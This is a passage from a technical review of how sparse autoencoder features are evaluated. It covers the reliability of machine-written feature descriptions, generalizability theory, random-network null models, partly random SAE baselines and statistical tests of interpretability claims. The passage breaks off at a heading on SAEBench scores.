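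However, the human ratings and the cosine score were based on much the same material. Raters saw lists of influential tokens, with some example sentences, and judged whether the tokens shared a topic, a grammatical role or a form. The cosine score measures the similarity of such tokens. Their agreement supports using the score as an automatic substitute for this rating task, as Li and colleagues recommend for large collections of concepts. This agreement doesn't show that someone who reads the list could predict when the concept will be active.

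Input and output readability correlated with each other at less than 0.15, which is lower than some of the correlations between readability and faithfulness (0.0 to 0.3). Averaging input and output readability into one score would make little sense, and a claim that a feature is readable ought to specify which kind is meant.

Li and colleagues had no human ratings or other criterion for faithfulness, so the evidence for validity comes from how the faithfulness scores correlate with one another. Their average correlation was about 0.5, clearly higher than their correlation with readability. But scores that shared a disturbance or an outcome agreed more, so some of the agreement comes from shared procedure. Scores based on the correct token agreed especially closely with those based on the model's predicted token, as expected, because a well-trained model often predicts the correct token.

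All of these scores measure how much a concept affects the output. Ablation changes the activations more when the concept is more active, so a strongly active direction can score high for that reason alone. The calculation also doesn't use any verbal description of the concept, so relabelling a feature from "computer networks" to "sarcasm" would not change its faithfulness score.

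## Scores for machine-written feature descriptions

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers have language models write the descriptions and grade them. The resulting autointerpretability scores depend on the description, unlike the faithfulness scores that Li and colleagues tested. But they also depend on choices of texts, prompts and models that have nothing to do with the feature.

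### How the pipeline works

A researcher runs the language model over a corpus of text and records where each feature is active. To get a description of one feature, the researcher gives passages in which it is strongly active to a language model called the explainer, which writes a sentence or two about what they have in common. Another language model, the scorer, receives this description along with new passages and predicts where the feature is active in them. The score measures how closely the scorer's predictions match the real activations.

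The passages used to write a description should not overlap with those used to score it, since a description could otherwise score well by fitting quirks of its own examples. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives the settings of SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs. The explainer receives 15 passages, including the feature's ten strongest. The scorer grades the description on 14 others, with two from among the strongest, two chosen at random, and ten drawn by a sampling rule that favours stronger activations.

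Four scores are in common use:

- *Simulation*: the scorer predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.
- *Detection*: the scorer sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. The score is the chance that a random activating passage ranks above a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.
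- *Fuzzing*: some tokens in each passage carry markers, and the scorer judges whether the feature is really active on the marked tokens. Guessing again gives 0.5.
- *Purity*: the scorer judges which passages express the described concept, and the score is high if these come first when the passages are sorted by activation. If they come first, second and fourth, the share of matches at those points is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the purity is the average, 0.92.

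A vague description can score well on detection when the non-activating passages are random. For example, "text about technology" would separate passages about routers from most other text, even if the feature responds only to the names of network protocols. Fuzzing is stricter because the scorer has to know which words activate the feature.

### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory has a single error term, so a researcher who reruns the pipeline with new passages and a new explainer can see that the scores changed but not which change was responsible. Generalizability theory splits this error into separate sources, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains.

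The researcher begins by choosing the object of measurement, which here is the feature. Facets are the conditions that could just as well have been different, such as the passages or the explainer. A variance component is the part of the variation in scores that one source contributes. If every feature gets a score on each of several random draws of passages, the model is

score = overall mean + feature + draw + remainder

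The feature term is the feature's average over all possible draws, relative to the overall mean. The draw term is a shift that affects every feature equally, for instance because the passages in that draw are easy. The remainder covers noise and any tendency of a draw to suit some features better than others. With F, D and R as the three variance components and n as the number of draws in the average,

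generalizability coefficient = F / (F + R/n)

dependability coefficient = F / (F + D/n + R/n)

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) recommends the generalizability coefficient for relative decisions, which use scores to rank objects or correlate the scores with something else. D is not an error for these decisions, because a draw that raises every score by 0.1 leaves the ranking unchanged. Absolute decisions, such as keeping every feature that scores above 0.7, call for the dependability coefficient, which counts D as error.

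If F is 20, D is 30 and R is 50, a single draw has a generalizability of 0.29 and a dependability of 0.20. Averaging ten draws raises them to 0.80 and 0.71. This kind of forecast is called a decision study, which *GeneralizIT* (Smith, Kline and Kline, 2024) describes as holding the estimated components fixed and varying the number of repeats.

With several facets, a decision study also shows which repeats are worth adding. Suppose the researcher uses one corpus, but features respond differently to different corpora, which adds a variance component of 10. Ten draws now give a generalizability of 0.57, and unlimited draws would give only 0.67. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks graded by language models, where running more test items does not reduce some components of error.

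The coefficients can be very uncertain when few objects are compared. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, estimated a generalizability of 0.251 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.879) for a composite of four safety benchmarks on six language models.

### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

The most detailed test of autointerpretability scores comes from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They used SAEs for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. Each experiment varied one part of the pipeline:

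- the corpus (the Pile, which is a mixed collection and the SAEs' training text, or C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code)
- the draw, with five random samples of ten passages from a feature's hundred strongest, each leading to a new description and a new score
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description scored on the same passages as the original.

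Gemini Flash was the scorer in every experiment. For each one, van der Ben and colleagues computed an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the variance between features divided by the sum of the variances between and within features. They call values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.50 poor.

| What varied | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
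| Corpus | Apertus | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

Drawing new passages changes nearly every score, whereas rewording a description has little effect except on fuzzing scores. One Pythia feature got the same description in three separate draws, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. Because the wording was identical, most of the difference must have come from the passages. Checking that two runs produce similar descriptions therefore can't replace comparing their scores.

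The small number of passages probably explains much of the unreliability. Detection usually used ten activating passages and ten others, with a yes-or-no answer for each, so changing one answer moves the score by 0.05. In the redraw experiment, the standard deviation between features was also about 0.05, so most features differed by only an answer or two. Simulation in principle needs a prediction for every token, but the prompt that van der Ben and colleagues published contains instructions to give one number per passage. A correlation over ten or twenty passages has a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3 when the true correlation is low.

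Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57 in almost every condition, close to chance, so there was little stable variation to measure. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude from fuzzing's low paraphrase ICC that it responds to surface wording, but the scorer might also have given different answers to the original wording if run twice. Scoring an unchanged description again would separate the two explanations.

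#### What a negative coefficient means

An estimate of variance can be negative, even though a true variance can't, because the usual calculation takes the variance between feature averages and subtracts the variance that noise alone would produce. The estimate is negative when the averages vary less than expected from noise alone.

For simulation and purity there is a more specific cause. The average simulation score over all features changed drastically from one draw to the next, and it did so in nearly the same way for both language models:

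| Draw | Pythia average | Apertus average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 | −0.004 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.004 |

Independent sampling for each of some 200 features would be very unlikely to produce such swings, and even less likely to produce the same swings in two unrelated models. The random number generator probably selected the same positions in every feature's list of a hundred passages. The average purity scores also moved together across the two models.

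The ICC that van der Ben and colleagues used for draws counts these common shifts as error, as a dependability coefficient does. They interpret the negative values as rankings "less consistent than chance", but a shift that affects all features equally cannot reorder them. If every feature had a score in every draw, the published means and standard deviations give a rough estimate of the generalizability of a single draw with the shifts removed. On Pythia, it is about 0.12 for both simulation and purity. On Apertus, it is about 0.04 for simulation and 0.01 for purity. These values are still very poor, but they suggest that averaging over draws could help for simulation on Pythia.

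### How far averaging can help

For detection, the common shift was tiny, so the published coefficients can be used directly in the Spearman–Brown formula. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 would require averaging about 14 draws on Pythia, where a single draw has a reliability of 0.178, and about 40 on Apertus, where a single draw has a reliability of 0.071. The Apertus figure is very uncertain because the 95% interval for its coefficient runs from 0.014 to 0.132, which corresponds to anywhere from about 20 to more than 200 draws.

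Each draw requires one call to write a description and another to score it, so 14 draws for all 16,384 features of the Pythia SAE would take about 459,000 calls. The Apertus SAE has 65,536 features and would need over five million. Scoring more passages per draw might be cheaper than adding draws, since it wouldn't require a new description each time.

The calculation assumes that errors in different draws are unrelated and that additional draws resemble the first five. It also treats the corpus, the explainer and the scorer as fixed. Forty draws would give a dependable estimate of how a feature scores on its hundred strongest passages from the Pile with Gemini Flash as the scorer, but not of how it scores on weaker activations or with a different scorer.

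Averaging also cannot help a score with no stable variance between features. If F is zero, F/(F + R/n) is zero for any n, and more draws only move every feature closer to the same average. Purity on Apertus comes close to this case. Its single-draw value is 0.01, so averaging even 100 draws would raise it to only 0.50.

Adding other scorer models may not help either. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same calls on several constructs, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in their scores came from differences between the calls. The paper says that whether combining models helps has to be tested, because adding a poor scorer to a good one can make the scores worse.

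### Comparing SAE architectures

Researchers often use autointerpretability scores to argue that one SAE design is better than another. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three designs. The standard design penalizes activity, BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

They then estimated how much of the variance in scores came from each source. The draw accounted for about half the variance in simulation scores and over 60% in purity scores. The corpus was the largest source for detection (60% on Pythia and 46% on Apertus). For fuzzing, the largest source was the corpus on Pythia (48%) and the paraphrase on Apertus (57%). Architecture accounted for 0–3%, except for detection on Apertus, where it reached 15%. These figures come from the full table in the appendix and differ somewhat from those in the main text.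 They conclude that researchers who use one corpus and one draw cannot reliably attribute a difference in scores to architecture.

That conclusion is sound when two papers use different pipelines. If one paper used draw 2 and another used draw 4, their average simulation scores on the same Pythia SAE would differ by 0.65, while the largest gap between architectures on Pythia was 0.15.

But when both architectures go through the same pipeline, a shift that affects both equally cancels out. The two language models in the table above show how well this can work. Each average moved by about 0.6 across draws, while the difference between them stayed between −0.004 and 0.068. The error of a comparison with shared draws is

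error variance of the difference = 2 × (V/m + I/n)

where V is the variance of scores between the features of one SAE, noise included, m is the number of features per SAE, I is the variance of the interaction between architecture and draw, and n is the number of draws. The common effect of the draw, however large, does not appear.

On Pythia, the Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.602 on simulation and the standard SAE averaged 0.756. With 250 features each, the first part of the formula gives a standard error of about 0.03, so the gap is about five standard errors and very unlikely to be due to which features were sampled. The gap might still change with a new draw or corpus. A Matryoshka SAE might do relatively better on code, for example. Van der Ben and colleagues did not estimate this interaction between architecture and conditions because they compared the architectures under only one set of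 conditions.

Another problem is that the variance shares add up to about 100% without any share for differences between features, although the stated model includes one. The shares also seem to measure different kinds of variation. Average detection scores on Pythia ranged only from 0.611 to 0.629 across draws. That shift would explain less than 2% of the variance in that experiment, yet the draw's share is 20%. The pipeline shares therefore seem to include changes in the scores of individual features, which mostly average out over a whole SAE. The architecture share can only reflect differences between averages, because a feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another. The architecture variance is also estimated from only three architectures, so it could easily be several times too small or too large.

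The results for Apertus give a better reason for caution. Its BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.508 on simulation in the architecture experiment but 0.672 in the explainer experiment, with the same corpus and explainer. The Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.675, so its apparent advantage of 0.17 is about as large as the difference between the two BatchTopK results. Random samples of features should rarely differ this much, so something in the procedure may have changed.

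### Stable averages, unstable rankings

An SAE's average detection score can stay stable while the ranking of its features changes. The Pythia average hardly moved between draws because errors that raised some features' scores and lowered others' nearly cancelled across 239 features. But a list of the ten best features depends on individual scores. Van der Ben and colleagues measured the overlap between such lists and divided it by the overlap expected by chance. For detection under redraw, the ratio was 2.09 on Pythia and 0.99 on Apertus. On Pythia, two draws shared fewer than one of their top ten features on average, while the lists before and after a paraphrase shared about nine.

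The top-ten lists of features can overlap little even when the ICC is high. Detection scores on Pythia had an ICC of 0.747 across the two explainers, but their top-ten lists appear to have shared only one feature. Ties probably contribute, because a score that moves in steps of 0.05 gives many of the top features the same value.

Average scores are stable for detection and fuzzing but not for simulation or purity under redraw, although Van der Ben and colleagues describe stability as the general pattern. A stable average shows only that the pipeline gives consistent results for one trained SAE. Retraining the SAE from a new random start can also change the average, and random networks can get similar scores.

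#### When the corpus changes the right answer

Low agreement between corpora is harder to interpret because features can behave differently in different kinds of text. For one Pythia feature, descriptions based on ordinary prose were about bacteria and disease, while those based on GitHub code were about computer viruses. Its simulation scores were 0.874 on the Pile and 0.793 on code. Both descriptions may be right if the feature responds to infection in a broad sense, and averaging over corpora would lose this information.

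Van der Ben and colleagues point out that agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, two collections of general text for which specialisation is a weaker explanation. However, changing the corpus also changes the individual passages, so some of the disagreement is the same noise that appears under redraw. Two draws from each corpus would separate this noise from the effect of the corpus. Comparing the ICCs from the two experiments would not, because an ICC also depends on how much the features' scores differ within each experiment. On Apertus, detection had a higher ICC across corpora (0.414) than across draws (0.071), even though the typical error was about twice as large, because the features' scores were far more spread out in the corpus experiment.

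#### A stability check

To catch such problems, van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the pipeline while varying one factor, by default the draw. A score passes if its ICC is at least 0.50 and the overlap between lists of top features is at least twice the chance level. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, the number and selection of passages, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. They don't include the scorer in this list. They held it fixed in their own study, but earlier work had found that it affects scores.

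The check suits someone who wants to pick out individual features for steering or closer study. None of the four scores would pass it when the sample is redrawn. The check is the wrong test for someone comparing whole SAEs, because a score can fail it for individual features and still rank SAEs consistently. A test for that use would run several SAEs through the same set of draws and corpora and see whether their ranking stays the same.

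### Human judgement as a criterion

Detection and simulation have a kind of criterion, because their predictions can be checked against the feature's real activations. Human judgement is needed to test the separate claim that people can understand the feature or use its description.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, regard human evaluation as the gold standard, but they question whether a feature must be describable in a sentence to be interpretable. Their main test, intruder detection, uses no descriptions. A person or language model sees five passages, four of which activate a feature at similar strength, and has to pick out the one that does not activate it. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs for a small language model. Their accuracy averaged 65% overall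 and 78% on passages from the top tenth of activations, so a pipeline that tests only the strongest passages will tend to overstate how interpretable its features are.

The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 tended to do well on the same features as people did (rank correlation 0.85), though it was somewhat less accurate overall. On 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87. Each feature had only three to five questions, so chance should have kept the correlation lower unless both people answered the same questions. If they did, the 0.87 shows that people agree about particular passages, but not that a feature would keep its score with new passages. Removing the description eliminates error from the explainer and the wording, but not from the choice of passages.

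Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that needs much less compute, which checks whether the passages that activate a feature have similar embeddings. Its scores correlated with human accuracy at only 0.48, perhaps because an embedding summarises a whole passage while many features respond to a single word in it.

People can also take the detection test. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), annotators read a description and chose which of two similar passages activated the feature. With the best method's descriptions, they chose correctly in 43.67 of 50 cases on average, where guessing would give 25. In *RouterInterp* (2026), two people and a language model did the same yes-or-no labelling task, and the model agreed with the people about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

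Opinions on a rating scale are a much weaker criterion. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) had 15 people rate a system's answers to questions about the components of two image networks. Nine people rated the answers for each network, so some rated both. They scored seven qualities, such as correctness and usefulness, from one to five. The ICC for a single rating averaged 0.066 for one network and 0.060 for the other. Averaging a network's nine raters raised it to only 0.377 and 0.353. Yet 78% and 76% of pairs of ratings were within a point of each other, which Chouman and colleagues take as strong practical agreement.

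The agreement between raters is weaker than it looks, because most ratings were high. If the raters had ignored the answers and given five points 35% of the time, four points 40%, three points 20% and two points 5%, their average rating would have been 4.05. Two raters would have agreed exactly in 32.5% of cases and to within a point in 78.5%. The actual figures for the first network were an average of 4.01, exact agreement in 32.1% of cases and agreement within a point in 78.4%.

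Chouman and colleagues attribute the low coefficients to experts, who rated about half a point lower than beginners but, they argue, agreed with them about relative quality. A gap of that size would account for only about a tenth of the variance, so removing it would barely raise the coefficients. Their evidence for the agreement is Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement) and came out at 0.260 and 0.083. Here it measures agreement about which of the seven qualities scored highest, not about which answers were better.

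Human agreement therefore depends heavily on the task. The raters in Li and colleagues' study, who agreed well, had a much more concrete question to answer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also found that people agreed less about whether a plan for testing a circuit explanation was sound than about other criteria. Agreement between people and language models was also lower on this criterion, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.48. The benchmark therefore does not use this criterion as an official score.

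## High scores for random networks and random features

If people who have never studied French do as well as fluent speakers on a French vocabulary test, the test is probably measuring something else, such as skill at guessing from similar English words. Interpretability researchers can make the same check with a null model, a comparison system that lacks the property a score is supposed to detect. For example, a score meant to detect what a network learned in training should fall when random weights replace the trained ones.

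Null models, such as random networks, provide a kind of discriminant evidence. A random network can have the same architecture and input text as the trained one, so if both get high scores, the score probably reflects something they share. Averaging over more passages would not reveal this problem, because it would only make the estimate of the random network's score more precise.

### Features of random networks

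Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- *Re-randomised*: random numbers replace every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each part of the network.
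- *Re-randomised except embeddings*: the same, but the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back keep their trained values.
- *Step 0*: the network as it was before training began.
- *Noise control*: the trained network receives a new random vector each time a token occurs, so the same word looks different every time.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and computed autointerpretability scores, mostly by fuzzing. On the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models, where random networks scored relatively low. An earlier test by the AI company Anthropic had also separated trained from random networks, but only for one-layer networks.

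Features from the noise control score near chance on fuzzing even though its weights are fully trained, while untrained networks score well. High fuzzing scores therefore seem to depend on whether a word produces similar activations each time it appears.

One feature from an untrained network was active on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, simulators called "task trainers", and running shoes. The feature responds to the word regardless of its meaning, so a description that names the word would predict its activity well and could get a high score.

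Heap and colleagues measured how common such features are with the entropy of the tokens that activate them:

entropy = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation, on its strongest passages, that falls on token t. With a base-2 logarithm, a feature active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

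High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is good, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy and its features had no pattern to describe. Entropy is more informative when combined with fuzzing scores. In random networks, features with higher entropy tended to have worse fuzzing scores, and only the trained network had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. The average score doesn't show this difference, because single-token features can raise it just as much.

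The fuzzing score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with a dictionary one thirty-second of the usual size and four active features per token instead of 32. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse, but their fuzzing scores were similar.

### Sparse structure without training

One explanation for these results is that random networks preserve structure that is already present in language. Most words and topics are absent from any given sentence, so a text can be represented by a long list z in which nearly every entry is zero. Suppose the input vector is x = Dz + noise, where each column of D is the direction for one entry. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W gives

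Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Only the directions differ. The list z is unchanged and still mostly zeros, so an SAE could find the new directions. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks with such steps can make even unstructured input look sparser. They do not determine which effect matters more in language models.

On this account, the SAE finds real patterns in a random network, and the descriptions of them may be accurate. Several researchers made a similar argument in an online discussion of the results, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. They blamed the scoring method more than SAEs and pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to describe. The blogger agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, also took the results as evidence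 that automatic descriptions are still poor. These writers defend SAEs but concede that the average score is weak evidence about what a model has learned.

Some scores do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for features among a model's raw dimensions, without an SAE. Scores on Qwen 3.5-4B averaged 0.801 with trained weights and 0.608 with random ones, and two other models showed similar gaps. The paper attributes the random networks' scores above 0.5 to similarities between the input embeddings, which fits the idea that random layers preserve structure. SAEs trained on chess-playing models also recover much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts tend to be rare and to correspond to particular words, while a useful chess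 concept need not be rare.

Agreement between separately trained SAEs can also distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports high detection scores for a random version of GPT-2, although SAEs trained on it from different random starts did not find the same features. But agreement also needs a null model. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that when training is limited, an SAE's reconstruction can appear to have stopped improving while its agreement with other SAEs is within 1.5% of the level expected from random dictionaries.

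### Random features in a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. They also ran a synthetic test with a known answer.

#### A test with planted features

For the synthetic test, Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. They gave four SAE architectures the correct dictionary size and number of active features. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality and is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always outputs the average.

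When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka architectures explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 99.9% of them.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Explained variance therefore did not indicate how many of the features an architecture had recovered.

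Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, which helps explain the high reconstruction scores. Korznikov and colleagues drew the features' frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2, so the most common 9% of features account for about 1 − 10^(−0.09 × 4.3), or 59%, of all activity. An SAE can reconstruct much of the data from these features while missing the rare ones, which might be the ones a researcher is looking for.

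The planted features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real network. TopK also did best on a second synthetic benchmark, whose features were correlated. Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless suspect that its success is an artefact of synthetic data, because on a real model TopK scored about the same as its partly random versions. This inference is weak because the synthetic test suggests that the usual scores can't detect whether an SAE has found the right features. Similar scores on a real model therefore don't show that TopK failed to find them.

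#### Three partly random SAEs

An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting one of these parts:

- *Frozen decoder*: the directions stay random, but the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions start out random and can move, provided that their cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at or above 0.8.
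- *Frozen encoder*: the weights that determine which text activates a feature stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They compared the baselines with fully trained SAEs on three scores that researchers use to judge features, including interpretability and sparse probing. They measured interpretability by a language model's accuracy on the detection task, which was 87% for the best baseline and 90% for the trained SAE. In sparse probing, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as positive sentiment, from a single feature, and it was 69% accurate with the best baseline and 72% with the trained SAE.

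Causal editing swaps feature values between inputs, for example to make a model place Paris in Japan while still having Parisians speak French. The score averages how well the intended fact changes and how well the other facts stay the same. The best baseline scored 0.73 and the trained SAE scored 0.72.

Each comparison uses the baseline that did best on that score, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

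| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Freezing the decoder is a poor null model for interpretability and probing scores. These scores depend only on when features are active, and the encoder can still learn useful activation patterns when the decoder's directions are random. The frozen encoder is a better comparison, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7, compared with the 0.5 that guessing would give.

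Causal editing does use the directions, but an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 rather than 0, because it fails on the first half of the score and succeeds on the second. As expected, one frozen-decoder SAE on Llama-3-8B scored 0.485, even though it explained none of the variance and its probes were at chance. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527, so the small gap between the two mostly means that the trained SAE barely worked either. On layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained SAE did work, the frozen-decoder SAE's gain over 0.5 was only about a quarter of the trained SAE's.

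The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on causal editing, but its directions are far from random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn 37 degrees from its random start. It could combine 0.8 of that starting direction with 0.6 of a meaningful one, which would give it a cosine of 0.6 with the meaningful direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the allowed range has practically no chance of containing any particular true feature, which rules out a close match but not a partial one.

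They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95. The score for causal editing fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, and the score for single-feature probing from 0.659 to 0.637. However, with the same type of random start and no movement, causal editing scored 0.562. About two-thirds of its gain over 0.5 at the stricter limit therefore depended on the small movement that limit still allowed.

#### Small gaps can be real

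Korznikov and colleagues describe the baselines as matching trained SAEs, but the trained SAEs often did better in their significance tests. Across 30 comparisons with three random seeds each, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on single-feature probing and 20 on causal editing.

The other comparisons don't show that the scores are equal, since three seeds give little power to detect a difference. For the probing scores of 0.721 and 0.692, the standard deviations imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.08 for the gap, which is compatible with either no advantage from training or a substantial one. A small gap can also matter in practice. With five features, the trained SAE's probes were wrong 15% of the time and the frozen decoder's 20%, a third more often.

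Trained dictionaries outperform random ones more clearly on other tasks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers use a few features to control the circuit that completes sentences with "Mary" or "John", and a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained SAE with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity on tasks such as matching statements in formal mathematics. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the researchers had decided in advance what result would count against it.

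### Explanations as statistical hypotheses

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and proposes treating explanations as statistical hypotheses and testing them against explicit alternatives.

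The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B null models, then computes

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. With one it is 0.5, and at least 19 are needed to show that a trained network beats the null at the usual 0.05 level. At that level, up to 5% of false findings would still pass the proposed test, and a researcher who tests every layer separately would also need to correct for multiple comparisons.

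The paper applies the test to probes on the language model BERT. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer, but their scores were not distinguishable at any layer from those of probes on 100 randomly initialised versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The test estimates what training added, so the other layers may still contain this information, much of which is available from the words themselves and survives random processing.

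The null model therefore has to fit the claim. In a test on Pythia-160M, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. Probes on the embeddings predicted the location of a named place with an R² (share of variance explained) of about 0.45. After the random layers this fell to about 0.38, while probes on the final trained layers did clearly better. A fully random network would also have removed what the embeddings had learned, so comparing against it would not have isolated the effect of training the later layers.

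An explanation can also beat a null model without being unique. Suppose a network copies its input to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. Both would beat a random network, but each leaves out half of the mechanism. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 would show that the circuit with only B is incomplete.

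### Which claims the scores support

The table lists five claims that someone might base on these scores, the evidence for each, and how often the researchers repeated the relevant tests.

| Claim | Does the evidence support it? | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| A description predicts when the feature is active | Yes, for text like the test text: scores fall to near chance when tokens lose their fixed vectors | Five seeds for the smallest Pythia model only |
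| The network learned the feature in training | Not from the average score, which can be as high for random networks | Five seeds for the smallest Pythia model only |
| The SAE learned when the feature should be active | In part: a frozen encoder does worse on interpretability and probing | Interpretability run once, probing with three seeds |
| The SAE learned a direction that can edit the model | Yes on one Gemma layer, where fully random directions do much worse | Three seeds |
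| The SAE found the network's true features | Not from explained variance, which was the same for good and poor recovery | Synthetic data only |

Heap and colleagues found the clearest overlap in large models, but they did not repeat the experiment on those models with several seeds. They got similar results with different SAE settings and, on two smaller models, with ten times as much training data. None of these tests shows that the network uses a feature as its description implies.

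A high score is stronger evidence that a feature was learned in training when fewer unlearned features score as high. Suppose 80% of learned features and 70% of unlearned features score above 0.8. A score above 0.8 then multiplies the odds that a feature was learned by only 80/70, or about 1.14. Among features that are active on many different tokens, the figures might be 40% and 5%, and the same score would multiply the odds by eight. Researchers could estimate the percentages for unlearned features by scoring features of similar entropy from random networks.

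## A benchmark for sparse autoencoders checked against known features

Null models can show that a score is high for the wrong reason, but researchers mostly use scores to choose between SAEs that all work to some degree. That works only if better SAEs get higher scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested whether they do on SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests.

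Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled eight kinds of test in *SAEBench* because most earlier work had compared SAEs only on sparsity and reconstruction. They tested more than 200 SAEs and found that the Matryoshka design reconstructed activations slightly worse than some rivals but did best on several other scores. Chanin, who also co-wrote *SAEBench*, examined six scores meant to reflect an SAE's overall quality.

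### The six scores

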